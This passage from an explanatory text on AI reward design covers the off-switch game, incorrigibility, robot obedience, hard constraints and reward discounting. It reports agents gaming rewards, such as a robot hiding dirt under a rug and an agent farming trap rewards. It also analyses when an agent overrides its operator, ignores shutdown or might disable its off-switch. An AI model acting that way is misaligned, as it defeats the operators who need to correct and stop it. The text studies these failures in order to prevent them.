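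*Assisted Robust Reward Design* also chooses the situations. After each revision, it proposes the situation in which the designer's next function is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the true one. In its user study, 14 robotics experts designed reward functions for a simulated car over four rounds. Some situations came from this method, some were random, and some ranked highest on a simple measure of difficulty.

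*Assisted Robust Reward Design* reports that its own method led to the fewest violations on new roads. The researchers counted seven types, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. The experts also rated the car's behaviour in the proposed situations as worse, which is useful during development because it reveals faults while they can still be corrected. A designer who searched only for violations would have missed several of the worst-rated cases, in which the car narrowly avoided a collision but committed none of the seven violations.

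All 14 experts came from the researchers' own institution, and the task was a simplified lane change. The method also needs a simulator with realistic situations. It must solve a planning problem for every candidate function in every situation it considers, and the study does not establish how to do this efficiently for agents that learn by trial and error. Since then, systems such as those in the BIRD benchmark have automated the revisions. A 2026 method, described below, estimates uncertainty during training instead of inferring the true function.

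### Asking before acting

An uncertain agent can also leave a decision to its operator. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when it has a reason to do so. The agent can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0, and the plan is worth U, which the human knows but the agent does not.

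If the human always decides correctly, waiting gives the agent U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, and its advantage is the smaller of these two amounts:

- P(U > 0) × the average of U when it is positive
- P(U < 0) × the average loss when U is negative

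In the database example, leaving the database running can take the place of switching off. Suppose data loss is equally likely to have a utility of −100 or −1,000. A restart then has a utility of either 8 or −1 relative to leaving the database running.

| Action | Expected utility compared with leaving the database running |
|---|---|
| Leave running | 0 |
| Restart without asking | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.5 |
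| Ask the operator | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 |

The agent gains 0.5 utility by asking. The game has no penalty for waiting, but a real agent would not ask if the delay reduced its utility by more than 0.5.

The agent also has less reason to ask permission when the operator makes mistakes. If the operator answers wrongly more than one time in nine, whichever value is correct, asking is worth less than 3.5 and the agent restarts without permission. If the agent is certain that a restart is worth 8, even a small chance of a wrong answer is enough to make it restart without asking. Overriding the operator is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off.

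A designer could make the agent defer more often by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful. In simulations, the agent achieved the most when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information. If there were another source, the agent might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needs from that source, and then deciding for itself.

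*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that an agent will defer to a human who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain, but leaves open how this result depends on the agent's initial probabilities.

### When the right utility is not among the candidates

Suppose the designer is sure that data loss is worth between −800 and −100. A restart is then worth between 91 and 98, which is more than 90. Asking the operator has no value because every candidate value leads to the same choice, and if the operator might make a mistake, the agent is better off not asking. The worst-case and minimax-regret rules also restart the database. But if data loss is really worth −10,000, restarting is a serious mistake that none of these designs prevents.

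*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes several scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the agent's reason to obey a shutdown command. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might not be certain that deferring would teach it the human's actual preferences.

Missing attributes cause a similar problem. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated agents that inferred a human's preferences from the orders they received, then decided whether to obey. An agent with a correct model did at least as well as one that always obeyed, because it could correct the human's mistakes. An agent whose model lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had always obeyed.

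For example, an operator might tell the database agent to leave a slow database alone because the other department's reports are running. If none of the agent's candidate utility functions accounts for the reports, the agent may find no explanation for the order and treat it as a mistake.

Adding irrelevant features to the agent's model had the opposite effect, making it obey more often than it would have with the correct model. The agent still eventually learned when to correct the human. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

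They also propose a test for missing features. The agent obeys the first ten orders whatever it thinks of them. For each order, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to take the ordered action. If the agent's set of features is complete, they nearly always should. If they often would not have, the agent keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. The test works only if some orders reveal the gap, so an operator who never mentions the reports gives the agent no warning.

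Operators can also lack information that the agent has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code fits. Only the user knows which version is installed, and the wrong code could crash the computer. If the agent always asks before running the code, a user with the old version should always refuse, even though the code may work. They can do better if the agent sometimes runs the code without asking. Always deferring to the user can therefore be the wrong policy, even when the user never makes a mistake and both want the same thing.

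Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module works correctly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility does not depend on the agent's task. An error in how the database agent values data loss would then not affect how it values obeying the command.

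### Hard constraints

A hard constraint forbids an action or limits a harm, regardless of which action the utility function ranks highest. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) examines what such a limit could guarantee. In its gridworld, a robot has to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, one at a time, but it can also cover them with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that look clean, so the robot is rewarded for covering dirt and picking it up, even if the dirt never reaches the bin.

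The robot trained on the sensor's score covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt or was still carrying some at the end. The robot trained on the revised score covered nothing and delivered two pieces, and its sensor score was the same as the first robot's.

In this grid, each piece of dirt that the sensor counts as removed has reached the bin, is under a rug, or is still in the robot's possession. This leads to an exact equation:

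gain in sensor score = pieces delivered + forbidden events

If a hard constraint allows at most K forbidden events, the robot must deliver at least as many pieces to the bin as the gain in sensor score minus K. With K at zero, every piece that the sensor counts as removed must be in the bin. A robot that does nothing also satisfies this constraint, so the utility function must still reward work.

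Osei proved this guarantee but did not test it, because the experiment used a penalty instead of a hard limit. With the penalty, Osei still counted one forbidden event. The robot covered nothing, so it must have ended the run still carrying dirt, although Osei describes the final policy as free of this behaviour. The penalty was also not the only change, because the second robot trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the first one. The experiment used a single layout, so it does not show whether the robot would behave well in another room.

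The larger difficulty is that someone has to know what to forbid. Osei's penalty targeted two known tricks, and the equation holds only because the grid allows no other tricks. A constraint is also an expert rule and can be wrong in the same ways. If the designer makes both "never restart in working hours" and "restart a failing database" hard constraints, a fault at 11:00 leaves the agent with no permitted action. An agent forbidden to close alerts without a repair can still mute them.

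*Assisted Robust Reward Design* avoids turning its seven violations into hard constraints for a related reason. Braking hard is normally bad driving, but it is justified when there is an accident ahead. Hard constraints are safer for actions that operators would reject in every case they can think of, such as deleting the only backup. Even then, someone should check whether the agent always has a permitted alternative.

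### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the value of actions whose rewards seem unreliable. The agent has five separate estimates of each action's value, and three annotators rate its reward. The agent then scores the action as:

score = average value / [1 + λ(α × disagreement between estimates + β × disagreement between annotators)]

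Disagreement is measured as a standard deviation. In the main experiments, λ was 2 and α and β were both 0.5. If an action has an average value of 4 and both standard deviations are 0.5, its score is 4 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 2.

In a 10 × 10 grid, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a goal and 4 points for each visit to any of three traps, even though the true objective penalized these visits. In the last 100 episodes, a standard learning agent visited the traps about 4,290 times, and the agent with discounting visited them 274 times, or 93.6 percent less often. An existing method for learning under constraints did not help, with about 4,301 visits.

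The agent with discounting earned only 1.23 points per episode, compared with 165.87 for the standard agent. Singha explains that avoiding the traps lowers the reward, but this cannot fully account for such a low score. The shortest route to the goal takes 18 steps, each of which subtracts 0.1 points, so an agent that went straight there would earn about 8 points. The agent with discounting had apparently learned to avoid most of the traps without learning to reach the goal reliably.

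The annotators were also simulated, and their ratings favoured the method because one annotator's were five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere. Disagreement between annotators therefore marked exactly the places the agent should avoid. In a smaller grid, the agent made about 4 trap visits without the annotators, compared with 16 for ordinary learning and almost none for the full method, so the agent's own estimates provided much of the protection. Training took two to three times as much computation.

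Real annotators may agree on a wrong answer. If every expert overvalues certainty, or nobody thinks of the reports, there is no disagreement to lower the score.

The formula also raises the score of a harmful action when its value is uncertain, because dividing a negative number by 2 brings it closer to zero. Suppose the database agent must choose between two actions that each have an average value of −10, and the estimates and annotators disagree only about the second. The second action might score −5, and the agent would prefer it. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for actions with a positive value. A designer could add a constant to make every value positive, but the size of the discount would then depend on the constant.
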